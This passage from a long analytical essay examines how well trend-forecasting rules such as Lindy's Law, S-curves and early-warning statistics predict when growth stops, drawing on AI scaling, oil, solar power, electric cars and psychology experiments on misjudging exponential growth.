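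Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. His default guess is therefore that it will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the formula behind this figure. If something has lasted t₀ so far, the chance that it reaches a total age of t is t₀/t. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9 chance of reaching nine years, and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending before then.

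The "another seven years" in this version is a median. The average remaining time is infinite, because a few very long-lived cases dominate it. Ord shows that the median and average remaining times can't both always equal the trend's current age. If the average equals the current age, t₀, the chance of reaching age t becomes (t₀/t)². A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining time is only 2.9 years. Alexander describes the rule both ways, but using the average instead of the median nearly doubles the probability that the trend ends within two years.

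### Gott's rule and Caves's critique

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by different reasoning. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, recounts that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that he was seeing it at a random moment in its existence. There was then a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence, which would mean it would last between one third and three times as long again, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

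Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. For a seven-year trend to last at least two more years, Y is 2/7 and the probability is again 7/9. Gott's usual 95% interval for the remaining time runs from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, which for AI scaling is about two months to 273 years.

Caves objects that Gott's rule leaves out what people already know about the thing they are predicting. Under the rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. The rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, but the prisoner knows there are exactly ten.

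In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) explains where the reasoning fails. About half the dogs in a large group of all ages are in the first half of their lives, but a particular 12-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. Once its age is known, the prediction depends on how long dogs generally live, not on the random timing of the observation. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

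Caves still considers the rule the best available when no time scale can be identified, which is close to Alexander's condition of true ignorance. So the disagreement is over whether AI is such a case. Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI closely expect developers to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres, which gives a rough time scale. He offers Lindy's Law to readers who don't trust those forecasters, but someone can distrust a forecast and still know a lot about chips, budgets and construction.

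Ord provides a justification that doesn't rely on a random visit. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. The longer it lasts, the less plausible a high chance becomes, so the expected remaining time grows. If every rate from zero up to some maximum K was equally likely at the outset, the probability of surviving to time t is:

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

For long times this approaches 1/(Kt), which gives the same 7/9. A version that counts whole years, based on a formula by Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an 80% chance that a seven-year trend lasts two more.

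Ord also notes that the effect fades over time if the risk of ending cannot be arbitrarily small, and disappears if that risk grows exponentially with age, as it does for people late in life. A trend that needs exponentially growing amounts of money, electricity or data could be in this position, because each additional year requires more than the one before.

### What to count, and from when

The rule's answer depends heavily on when the trend is said to have begun. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this as a general difficulty, asking how to define the thing whose age is being counted. Alexander's two posts mention several possible starting dates for AI, and the formula gives a different answer for each:

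| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% |
| 2024, models that reason step by step before answering | 2 years | 50% |

The follow-up also applies the rule to the wait for the next breakthrough. Alexander estimates a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer arrives within three years, and a 50% chance that it takes more than nine. If language models stalled soon, AI progress could therefore stay flat for a long time, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that a stall in scaling would last only a few months. He has reasons to expect a shorter wait, such as the growing number of AI researchers, but they come from knowledge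 of the field, not from the rule.

People also probably don't look at AI at a random moment in its development. Gott went to Berlin as a tourist, for reasons unrelated to the Wall's age, but people start plotting and debating a trend once it has become large or fast enough to notice. It isn't obvious whether that tends to happen early or late in the trend's life.

Another problem is that the same rule gives a very different result when it is applied to the level of a measure instead of its age. Ord notes that a similar effect can occur in quantities that build up over time, such as an album's sales. In the worked example, the measure stands at 1 and the threshold is 16. When the rule is applied to the level, it predicts a median ceiling of twice the current level and only about a 6% chance (one in sixteen) that the measure ever reaches the threshold. When it is applied to the age of a seven-year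 trend, it gives an 84% chance that exponential growth continues for the 16 months needed to reach the threshold.

Both figures assume that we don't know where the ceiling is, so that uncertainty alone doesn't justify either alarm or calm. Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some dangerous level, and asks them for a model or a reason to reject Lindy's Law. People who claim that AI will reach that level should also explain where they think the ceiling is and where the danger begins. If a response takes 12 months, the exponential in the example leaves four months to produce that explanation.

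## How reliable were early warnings in energy and consumer technology?

Forecasters in energy and consumer markets have used S-curves for decades, often with more data than anyone has on AI. One of their forecasts became famous for being right. In many others, they predicted a turning point long before it came, and in some they expected growth to continue when it was about to stop.

### Oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would peak around 1970. His method assumes that a region's cumulative production follows an S-curve whose ceiling is all the oil the region will ever produce. Annual production then follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks where the S-curve is steepest.

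Hubbert took the ceiling on total production from estimates of how much oil could be recovered, not from the production data, and worked out the peak for two of those estimates. With 150 billion barrels, production would peak around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. A third more oil would delay the peak by only about five years, because growing production would use it up quickly.

US oil production did peak in 1970, about 17% above the higher of Hubbert's two curves, and then declined for most of the next four decades. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s it stayed within about 10% of the forecast. That is a remarkable result for a date set 14 years in advance, and it depended on outside information about the ceiling.

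But the amount of recoverable oil grew when horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing allowed companies to extract oil from shale, which earlier estimates had mostly left out as too expensive to recover. US output fell to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, roughly half its 1970 level, then rose and passed the old record in 2018. By 2023 it was about a third higher than in 1970. Anyone who checked Hubbert's forecast in 2005 would have found it confirmed and had little reason to expect a second rise.

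His forecast for the world did much worse. Sandberg and colleagues report that he expected global oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and that researchers have regularly predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept increasing. The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell, for example, expected the peak by 2007. Not all of these forecasters fitted S-curves directly, but they had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

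Economics may explain part of the difference between the two forecasts. When American fields became expensive to develop, buyers could import cheaper oil, so US production could fall without a shortage. The world as a whole can't import oil, so if supply runs short, the price rises, companies drill where it wasn't profitable before, and the recoverable total grows. Oil is finite, so total extraction has a ceiling, but the timing of a peak depends on how much companies can extract at a price buyers will pay.

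Many forecasters now expect oil to peak because demand will fall, not because supply will run out. The expected date of that peak has also moved. The International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote in the frequently asked questions to its *World Energy Outlook 2020* that growth in global oil demand would end within ten years in its scenarios. In 2025 the agency brought back a scenario in which demand for oil and gas keeps rising for decades, according to *IEA*, Carbon Brief's article on that year's outlook.

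### Solar power

Solar power forecasts are the best-documented case of repeatedly predicting a turning point too early. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) compared the solar scenarios in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Between 1998 and 2010, the IEA projected growth of 16% to 32% a year, while actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, capacity grows almost sixfold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%.

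The gap did not close as data accumulated. The table compares some later IEA figures for total installed capacity, in gigawatts (GW), with the outcome. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* provide the comparisons for the 2010 outlook, and Carbon Brief's *IEA* (2017) provides the 2017 projection.

| IEA publication | Projected capacity | What happened |
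|---|---|---|
| 2010 outlook | 180 GW in 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| 2010 outlook | 294 GW in 2030 | Passed more than ten years early |
| 2016 outlook, main scenario | 949 GW in 2030 | 953 GW by the end of 2021 |
| 2017 five-year forecast | 740 GW in 2022 | 1,185 GW by the end of 2022 |

Counts of solar capacity aren't fully comparable, since some use the panels' rated output and others use the smaller amount that reaches the grid. This difference could explain some of the gaps, but not a total reached nine years early.

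Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, which compares each year's IEA outlook for annual solar additions with actual installations. Each outlook starts from the latest data, which is higher than the year before, and projects roughly constant annual additions from there. According to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), the IEA projected in early 2016 that the world would add about 50 GW a year. It added 74 GW that year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the baseline in the 2018 outlook had additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035. Three years after that outlook was published, annual additions were about 180 GW.

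A projection that has additions level off immediately puts the turning point in the present, as fits to early data also tend to do. The IEA made this mistake with a large simulation model of the energy system, so it isn't limited to curve fitting.

The expectation of slower growth was partly right. From January 2015 to the end of 2022, solar capacity rose from 180 to 1,185 GW, or about 27% a year, well below the 38% average of the earlier period. But each year's additions still tended to exceed those of the year before, as they do on any S-curve before its inflection point. Someone could have correctly predicted the fall in percentage growth and still been badly wrong about how many panels people would install.

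Koomey points to a contradiction in the projections. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubled. If the world had about 500 GW and added 100 GW a year for two decades, the total would double a little more than twice, and at that rate costs would fall by 40% to 50%. Lower prices should lead people to buy more panels each year, but the projections keep annual additions flat. Koomey suspects that the model had built-in limits on how much variable renewable power a grid can take. He and his colleagues had found such limits in a US government model in 1999, and those limits held back wind power even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes.

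Creutzig gives several other reasons. Energy models represented a mixture of subsidies, targets and mandates as a single carbon price. They also assumed that people always choose the cheapest option, although some households paid extra for solar panels on their own roofs, and they underestimated the cost of competing technologies.

Other forecasters also underestimated solar growth. Even Greenpeace, which had reason to be enthusiastic, published scenarios from 2007 to 2010 that were too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast between 124 and 157 GW of additions for 2021, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Actual additions were about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 180 GW in 2021.

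It was also possible to overestimate solar growth. In 2017, researchers at LUT University in Finland published a scenario for a fully renewable power system that had 1,168 GW of solar capacity in 2020, compared with an actual 773 GW. The scenario described what a goal would require and wasn't a prediction, but a reader who used it as one would have been further off than a reader of the IEA's 2016 outlook, which had 481 GW for 2020.

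### Are scenarios forecasts?

The IEA tells its critics that it never made a forecast. Its 2020 reply states that the outlook's main scenario shows where announced policies would lead, and that its staff don't try to guess which policies governments will adopt later. The IEA's *Understanding the World Energy Outlook scenarios* (2019) describes the purpose as holding up a mirror to policymakers' plans. By this account, solar outgrew the projections because governments later introduced new policies.

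This is a good defence of the early outlooks. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* gives the example of China, which in 2008 set a 2020 target of 1.8 GW of solar power and by the end of 2016 had raised it to 105 GW. A scenario limited to announced policies could not have included that 58-fold increase.

Policy changes explain the errors in later projections less well. If policies were as likely to weaken as to strengthen, the errors should have gone in both directions, but for solar they went the same way for more than a decade. Policies also depended on the trend, because falling costs made ambitious targets cheaper to adopt, and the targets brought costs down further. The IEA itself describes this cycle in China. Koomey also objects that if policy had caused the growth, keeping the same policies should have produced more growth rather than none.

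The defence also doesn't cover everything the agency published. The 740 GW figure in the table comes from a separate annual report on renewables, which the IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) calls a "market analysis and forecast". That report looked only five years ahead, and the outcome was 60% higher than it forecast.

According to pv magazine, Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said in 2015 that the agency's projections for hydropower and wind, which made up 95% of its renewable projections, had been "on the dot", and that solar was only 0.1% of the world's energy mix. This was reasonable as a description of 2015, since an error in so small a share hardly affects the total. But a share of 0.1% that grows by 38% a year reaches 10% in about 14 years. When a quantity is growing fast, its small share today is a poor guide to how much an error in the growth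 rate will matter later.

The IEA has since changed some of its methods. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* reports that the 2020 outlook revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, which raised its projections considerably. Yet later IEA scenarios still show annual solar additions levelling off. Gabriel Lopez and two colleagues at LUT University, writing in pv magazine, note that additions in the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, its most ambitious, peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024. The 2025 outlook's Current Policies Scenario holds additions at around 540 GW a year, similar to the 2024 level, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Additions may really be close to levelling off this time, but the IEA's previous projections can't settle that, since they would have looked the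 same either way.

People use the IEA's scenarios to judge how much time they have, whatever the IEA intends. Creutzig notes that researchers often calibrate the scenarios behind United Nations climate assessments against the IEA's. A scenario that assumes no new policies can be useful for deciding which policies to adopt, but it is a poor guide to when a trend will reach a given level.

### New products and the Bass model

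Companies face the same forecasting problem when they launch a product and want to know how many people will eventually buy it. The most widely used model for this comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. It assumes that people buy for two reasons. Some, the innovators, decide on their own, and others, the imitators, buy because they see that other people already have. In the notation used for the logistic curve, the equation is:

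y′ = (p + q × y/L)(L − y)

Here y is the number of people who have bought the product so far, and L is the number who eventually will. The second bracket is the number of remaining buyers, and the first is the chance that each of them buys in the next unit of time. That chance is the sum of a constant, p, for innovation, and a term for imitation, q × y/L, which grows with the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation with growth rate q.

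For consumer durables, researchers often find values near p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With those values, sales peak a little over six years after the launch, when about 46% of eventual buyers have bought. Multiplying out the brackets shows what early sales can reveal:

y′ = pL + (q − p)y − (q/L)y²

When y is small, the last term is negligible. Early sales therefore depend on the product of p and L, so a small market with many innovators can have similar early sales to a large market with few. For example, one product might have a market of 10 million buyers and the values above, and another a market of 20 million, p = 0.015 and q = 0.365. After four years, the first would have sold 2.33 million units and the second 2.47 million, a difference of 6%. Sales would peak after about six years for the first product and more than eight for the second.

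Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined Bass model fits to real and simulated sales. The estimated market size was often close to the number of units sold by the end of the data, and the estimate of imitation tended to fall as they added later data. A company that relied on such a fit would conclude, year after year, that it had reached most of its customers.

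Picking a different curve doesn't solve this. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and tested whether measures of fit could identify the right model. Meade and Islam concluded that fit alone was an inadequate guide, because the time series contained too little information to show which model had produced it.

The timing of an S-curve can be uncertain even when its ceiling is known, as with electric cars in Britain, whose share of new car sales can't exceed 100%. *Electric Vehicle transition in the UK* (2020) used an S-curve fitted to data from March 2011 to March 2020 to forecast that battery electric cars would exceed 80% of new vehicle sales by 2030. Their share was 26.2% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a study of British electric car users.

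If electric cars' market share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of electric to other cars grows by a constant percentage each year. The share rose from 0.7% in 2019 to 16.5% in 2023 (figures for the earlier years are from the used-car website Auto Trader), so the ratio more than doubled each year. From 2023 to 2026 it grew by only about 22% a year. At that pace, electric cars would have around 44% of the market in 2030, compared with around 91% at the earlier pace. To reach 80% by then, the ratio would have to grow by about 83% a year.

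The forecast could still come true, partly because British law now sets carmakers a target of 80% electric sales by 2030, which sales data from before 2020 did not reflect. The target for 2026 is 33%, and the market is missing it so far. If the share does reach 80%, it will be hard to tell how much of the rise is due to the S-curve and how much to the mandate.

### Which cases count?

People who think forecasters underestimate fast-growing technologies, including Scott Alexander, often cite solar power. Other examples could support the opposite view. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it ended up with just over 100. The clock speed of desktop processors doubled about every two years, from about 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and then almost stopped rising. Twenty years later the fastest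 ran at around 6 gigahertz, whereas continued doubling would have taken them to several thousand gigahertz.

Processor clock speed is a useful counterexample because it had grown quickly and regularly for a long time. The growth stopped because faster chips produced more heat than anyone could remove at a reasonable cost. Manufacturers then put several cores on each chip, so computing power continued to grow even though clock speed didn't. Whether the trend ended depends on which measure is used.

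A fairer test uses all the projections from one source, including forgotten ones. Lopez and his colleagues came close to this with the outlooks the IEA published between 1993 and 2022. They found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar and other variable renewable power were far too low.

In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke used their data to look at other energy sources. The IEA projected a massive expansion of coal power in its outlooks from 2006 to 2008, but had cut that projection substantially by 2010. Its scenarios for meeting climate goals showed rapid growth in nuclear power, which has fallen short of every one of them since 2010. The nuclear case is weaker evidence than coal because those scenarios were built around goals rather than extrapolated from trends. Still, the IEA's projections were about right for total demand, too low for solar and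 too high for coal, so readers could draw a different lesson from each chart.

*Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the American clean-energy research organisation RMI, finds a similar split in more recent outlooks. People adopted solar power, wind power and electric cars up to two to three times as fast as in the IEA's 2019 Current Policies Scenario, but emissions have not fallen as they do in the agency's net-zero scenario.

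One possible general rule is that forecasters underestimate technologies that factories mass-produce and that get cheaper with every doubling of output. Solar panels and batteries fit this description, and nuclear plants don't. The mechanism is plausible, and Koomey's argument about costs would have let someone apply the rule in advance. But the rule doesn't predict how long costs will keep falling, and people who list suitable technologies today already know which ones succeeded. The record justifies distrusting any projection that bends right after its last data point without giving a reason, but not assuming that the next trend will behave like solar panels rather than processor speeds.

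### Statistical signals before a tipping point

Another approach to early warning uses the fluctuations around a trend instead of the trend itself. Researchers developed it for systems with a tipping point, where a small additional push causes a large change, as when a clear lake turns murky. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that very different systems behave alike as they approach such a point. The forces that return the system to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, which is called critical slowing down.

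A simple equation describes it. If x is the distance from the usual state, then:

x(t+1) = αx(t) + ε

Each day a fraction α of yesterday's deviation remains, and a new random shock, ε, comes on top. The fraction α is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. As α approaches 1, recovery slows down and the shocks pile up. The variance of x, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − α². The equation gives these values:

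| Autocorrelation, α | Days to recover 75% of the way from a shock | Variance, relative to that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 138 | 50 |

Rising autocorrelation and variance are supposed to indicate that the tipping point is getting closer, so an observer doesn't need to know where it is.

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for these signals in Britain's used-car market. They used daily Auto Trader data from 2018 to July 2023 to measure the share of car advert views that went to electric cars. They describe the market as being in a stable state dominated by petrol and diesel cars, and say it reaches a tipping point when enough people have switched for the rest to follow without a further push. The tipping point comes early on an S-curve, well before the turning point.

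Five events caused a sudden jump in interest, including the government's announcements of a ban on new petrol cars, a fuel shortage in September 2021 and two spikes in fuel prices in 2022. Interest returned to normal fairly quickly after the jump of November 2020, but took more than six times as long after the one in June 2022. Boulton and colleagues then removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance within a two-year window, which they moved forward one day at a time. Both increased, with autocorrelation scoring 0.76 and variance 0.89 on a scale where 1 means a constant rise and 0 means no trend. When they randomly reshuffled the data, autocorrelation rose as strongly in 1.6% of cases, and variance in fewer than 0.1%.

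They also found that views of electric cars costing £10,000 to £20,000 rose abruptly from December 2022, and suggest that this part of the market may already have tipped. However, the warning signals in the separate price bands generally weren't statistically significant.

In the published peer review of Boulton and colleagues, Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out that neighbouring two-year windows share nearly all their data, so a single spike raises the variance in every window that contains it. Five and a half years of data hold only two complete windows that don't overlap, which is very little evidence for a trend. He also doubted the reshuffling test, because it destroys the day-to-day memory in the data. Boulton and colleagues replied that the test was meant to do this, and that the result held for other window lengths. Their reply is only partly convincing. The test shows that the data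 differ from a series with no memory at all, but the relevant comparison is with a market whose memory is steady, which can also produce long rises by chance.

Gianluca Grimalda, the other referee, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to infer a coming switch from four episodes of slowing down. The episodes also had different kinds of causes. A government announcement is over in a day, while fuel can stay expensive for weeks, so interest in electric cars may have lasted longer in 2022 because its cause lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues think measuring each recovery relative to its own jump removes such differences, but this corrects for the size of a shock, not its duration.

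A dealer could also have predicted the timing of the change about three years ahead by counting leases in 2020, without any statistics on fluctuations. Sales of new electric cars rose sharply that year, many of them on three-year leases, and those cars began to reach the used market in March 2023. Boulton and colleagues report that the extra supply pushed prices down and plausibly caused the upturn in views.

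The market has kept growing since. Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026) quotes a dealer who put growth at 32% in the first quarter of 2026, after 45% in the previous 12 months, and named higher fuel prices as one cause. This growth fits the study's prediction, but it also fits an ordinary S-curve with no tipping point. The term "tipping point" isn't precise enough to test if dealers were still describing the market as "at" one three years after parts of it had supposedly passed one.

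### False alarms and selected histories

Much of the evidence for these signals comes from looking back at systems known to have tipped. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed why this misleads. They simulated systems that weren't losing stability but sometimes switched to another state by chance. Among the runs that switched, the usual warning signals appeared too often in the data from before the switch. Selecting only those runs can itself produce this excess, because a system usually has to drift away from its normal state for several steps in a row to switch by chance, and that drift looks like slow recovery.

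In early warnings, the prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse how often a signal precedes a tipping point with how often a tipping point follows a signal. Suppose an observer monitors 100 markets, of which five will tip. If the signal appears in four of those five and in 20% of the other 95, the observer gets four correct alarms and 19 false ones. Only about one alarm in six is correct, even though the signal appeared in 80% of the markets that tipped.

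Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that autocorrelation and variance can rise for reasons other than an approaching tipping point, so they look for independent evidence that one exists. They cite Norway, where electric cars already dominate. This makes a tipping point in Britain more plausible, but it doesn't show how often the same signals appear in markets that never tip. Finding that out would require running the same analysis on products that seemed promising but never took off.

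### Could such signals work for AI capabilities?

The method requires a system that rests near a stable state while whatever pushes it towards the tipping point changes slowly. The system must also receive small random shocks, and someone must measure it often enough to see it recover from them. Boulton and colleagues concede that the large spikes in their data violate the usual assumption about random shocks. They also note that a very fast push, such as a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars, could leave no time for a signal to appear.

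A series with one record per AI model, such as benchmark scores or METR's time horizons, meets almost none of these conditions. It has no stable state to return to, since the scores have been rising for years. Each point belongs to a different model, so a score above the trend isn't a shock from which the same system later recovers. Some of the scatter is error in the tests. If the series includes only the best score so far, it can't fall, so there is no recovery to observe.

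Another obstacle is the small number of data points. Two years of daily data contain about 730 observations, but two years of monthly model releases contain only 24. With that few, the typical error in an autocorrelation of 0.5 grows from about 0.03 to about 0.18, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be indistinguishable from chance. Monthly data also miss most recoveries. Even if 95% of a disturbance remains from one day to the next, only about a fifth is left after 30 days. Companies also don't release models at regular intervals.

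More frequent releases wouldn't fix the mismatch, because critical slowing down occurs when a stable state is about to disappear, whereas a logistic curve passes its turning point without losing stability. Even perfect data on AI capabilities would therefore give no such signal before growth began to slow. Daily figures on how people use AI, such as the share of customer enquiries a company leaves to it, would be more comparable to the car adverts. They could perhaps show that an old way of working was about to be replaced, but they would measure people's habits rather than what the models can do.

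## Why does gradual growth fail to alarm people?

Without a reliable statistical signal, recognising a trend in time depends on someone judging where ordinary figures are heading and acting on that judgement while everyone else carries on as usual. Psychologists have studied both steps and found that people often fail at each.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine out of ten participants gave an answer less than half that.

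In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers summarise the error in a simple model. People correctly multiply by the same factor each year, but their factor is far too small. If the true factor is e^b, theirs is roughly e^(βb), and β was typically below 0.2. With b = 1 and β = 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and so expects 148 to grow to about 400 in five years. Adding the last year's increase five more times would give over 600, so this estimate is even lower than the "linear thinking" that psychologists often blame would produce.

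Someone asked about pollution might give a low answer because they reasonably expect the rise to slow, since few real quantities nearly triple every year for long. Wagenaar and Timmers ruled this out in a later experiment by telling 128 psychology students in Leiden to assume that the process would continue uninhibited, and the students still gave answers that were far too low.

The same experiment tested whether more data would help. Some students saw the climb from 3 to 148 as three figures (3, 20, 148), and others saw five or seven figures along the same curve. The correct answer was about 8,100. The lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the results imply typical answers of about 780 for three figures, 440 for five and 320 for seven. They suggest that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when the figures come more often. Frequent updates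 on a gradual trend could therefore make it look less alarming.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people misjudge exponential growth considerably less when it is presented as a decreasing series. About a quarter of participants who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers. A hospital could apply this by reporting beds per patient instead of patients per bed.

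Few people notice that they misjudge exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer ran an experiment that paid for correct answers and found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

*Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to epidemic growth, shows how late the error can become obvious. If an Olympic swimming pool starts with one drop of water and the amount doubles every ten seconds, the pool is only about 1.5% full after five minutes but overflows in six.

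### Correcting the error

In March 2020, COVID-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted that month with American participants. In the first, people estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although their guesses for the early days were higher.

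In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume steady growth. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group had to work it out in five three-day steps, and its final estimates were 173% higher than those of the group that answered in one go.

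In both studies, the group that received help also supported social distancing more, but the evidence for this is modest. The p-values were 0.019 and 0.024, so chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 40 or 50 studies. P-values also don't measure how far opinions moved. In the second study, participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, since the instructions told them which mistake people usually make.

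A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), likewise reports that a short educational message can reduce the bias and increase support for restrictions. Earlier experiments had mostly found that instruction didn't help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more ready to learn because the pandemic threatened them personally and was constantly in the news. If so, the same instruction may be less effective for a trend that hasn't yet affected anyone's life.

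Another approach is to describe the growth differently. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested four descriptions of the same outbreak on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or technology. The outbreak started with 974 cases and grew by 26% a day, so it doubled every three days. The students answered without calculators.

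| What students were told | What they estimated | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

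The median answer in the first row corresponds to growth of about 10% a day. The last version is easier because it only requires counting. Going from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days.

The wording also changed how much students thought a response would achieve. In the scenario, measures such as distancing cut growth to 9% a day and prevent about 985,000 cases in the first 30 days. Among students shown growth rates, the median estimate was 8,600 cases avoided, less than 1% of the true figure. Among those shown doubling times and asked how much time the measures would gain, the median estimate was 50 days, which is correct. People who underestimate growth also underestimate the value of slowing it, and both errors give them a reason not to act.

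Guessing can't fully explain the correct answers. Thirty days is an obvious guess, but with doubling times the median answer was also correct for the slower outbreak, which takes 80 days to reach a million cases. The disease was hypothetical, the students had no financial reason to be accurate, and Schonger and Sele didn't measure support for any policy. The shares in the table include only underestimates of growth, so a student who expected a million cases within a week counts as unbiased. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), by the same researchers, reports the same figures, so it isn't an independent replication.

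None of these experiments used an AI trend, but the same arithmetic applies. In the earlier example, a measure starts at 1, doubles every four months and reaches a danger threshold of 16 after 16 months. Someone who used only about 40% of the true exponent, as the students in the first row of the table did, would expect it to take 40 months. "It doubles every four months and needs four doublings" is much harder to misjudge than "it grows by 19% a month". AI measures are also less familiar. Most people have some idea what a thousand infections means, but not what a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index means, so even a correct extrapolation may not worry anyone.

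### Linear and logarithmic charts

Charts can also change how people judge growth. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents the same curve of American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, about half of them on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one. Their published regressions imply these results:

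| | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the period with more new deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Did so for an invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Made an accurate forecast for a week later | 41% | 30% |
| Made an unreasonable forecast | 53% | 64% |

A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a standard statistical model, and as unreasonable if it fell outside the 99% interval.

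The first two questions favour the linear chart because it shows absolute increases directly. A question about percentage growth would have favoured the logarithmic chart. The logarithmic group also forecast more deaths, so these results don't show that a logarithmic axis made people expect too few.

Romano and colleagues also report mixed effects on attitudes. People who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis than those who saw the logarithmic one, and they wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer. But they were less supportive of closing those businesses in the first place and less willing to wear masks. The researchers suggest that the flattening logarithmic curve gave the impression of a peak, which would call for strict but short measures.

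The effects on policy views may not be real, because they appear only after the researchers adjust for other answers, including whether participants understood the chart and made a sensible forecast. The type of chart had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a false difference. In the simple comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, none of the four policy answers differed significantly, and the difference in worry was borderline (p = 0.08). *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi et al., 2020) found that in Canada the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

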